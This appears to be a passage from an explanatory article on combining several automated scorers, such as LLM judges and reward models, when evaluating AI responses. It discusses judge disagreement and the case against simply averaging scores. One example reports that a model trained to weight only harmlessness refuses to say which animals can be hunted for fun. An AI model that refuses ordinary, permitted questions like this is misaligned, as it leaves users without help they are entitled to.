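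Reading the disputed responses can also show why the scorers disagree. In one of the rubric experiments, one question was whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother, and the rubric explicitly required the answer to be no. The response argued that overriding the refusal could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 out of 5, while a DeepSeek judge rated it 1.96. Reading the response is enough to tell that the lower rating is more trustworthy, because the response contradicts the rubric.

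If the budget allows more scoring, adding responses per prompt is often better than adding prompts. Wen and colleagues found that, for the same total number of responses, test sets with more responses per prompt generally predicted the results of optimisation better than test sets with more prompts. The advantage mostly disappeared when they fixed the number of human comparisons instead, so this advice applies more to automatic scoring than to human labels.

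### Should scorers be averaged?

Averaging the scores into one number is simpler and reduces random errors, and ensembles of reward models often select better responses than single models do. But averaging assumes that the scorers are meant to measure the same thing, and sometimes they disagree because people disagree.

Lee and colleagues found that their two training reward models, one for harmlessness and one for helpfulness, ordered only 26% of response pairs the same way (Kendall's tau of −0.48). The models have the same architecture and learned from two halves of the same dataset, so they probably disagree because they embody different values rather than because their methods differ. When someone asked the trained language model which animals they could hunt for fun, it listed deer, ducks and turkeys if all the weight was on helpfulness, and refused to answer if all the weight was on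 harmlessness. Averaging the two scores could rate both responses as mediocre, even though probably no one would judge either response that way.

Averaging can also dilute a good scorer with a worse one. In the rubric experiments, training on the plain average of Gemini's and DeepSeek's ratings gave a HealthBench score of 30.7, between the 29.6 and 33.8 from training on each judge's ratings alone. Leaving out the roughly 5% of responses with the largest disagreements raised the score to 34.7, but Liu, Harrington and colleagues warn that this filter could discard cases in which one judge correctly flagged a safety problem that the other missed. Losing those examples may be acceptable in training, but they are some of the most important responses to look at in an evaluation.

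These are good reasons not to report only an average, but evaluators can still use several scorers. Human labels can help separate errors from differences in values if several people judge each disputed response. If nearly everyone agrees with one scorer, as they presumably would over the yogurt question, the other scorer is wrong and its score deserves no weight. If people split, and the same people take the same side on similar questions, both scorers may be accurately predicting what different groups want. The evaluator should then report the results separately, for example that A wins 62% of comparisons on helpfulness and 41% on harmlessness. Anyone who needs a single ranking has to choose how to weight these results, and should report the weights with the ranking.
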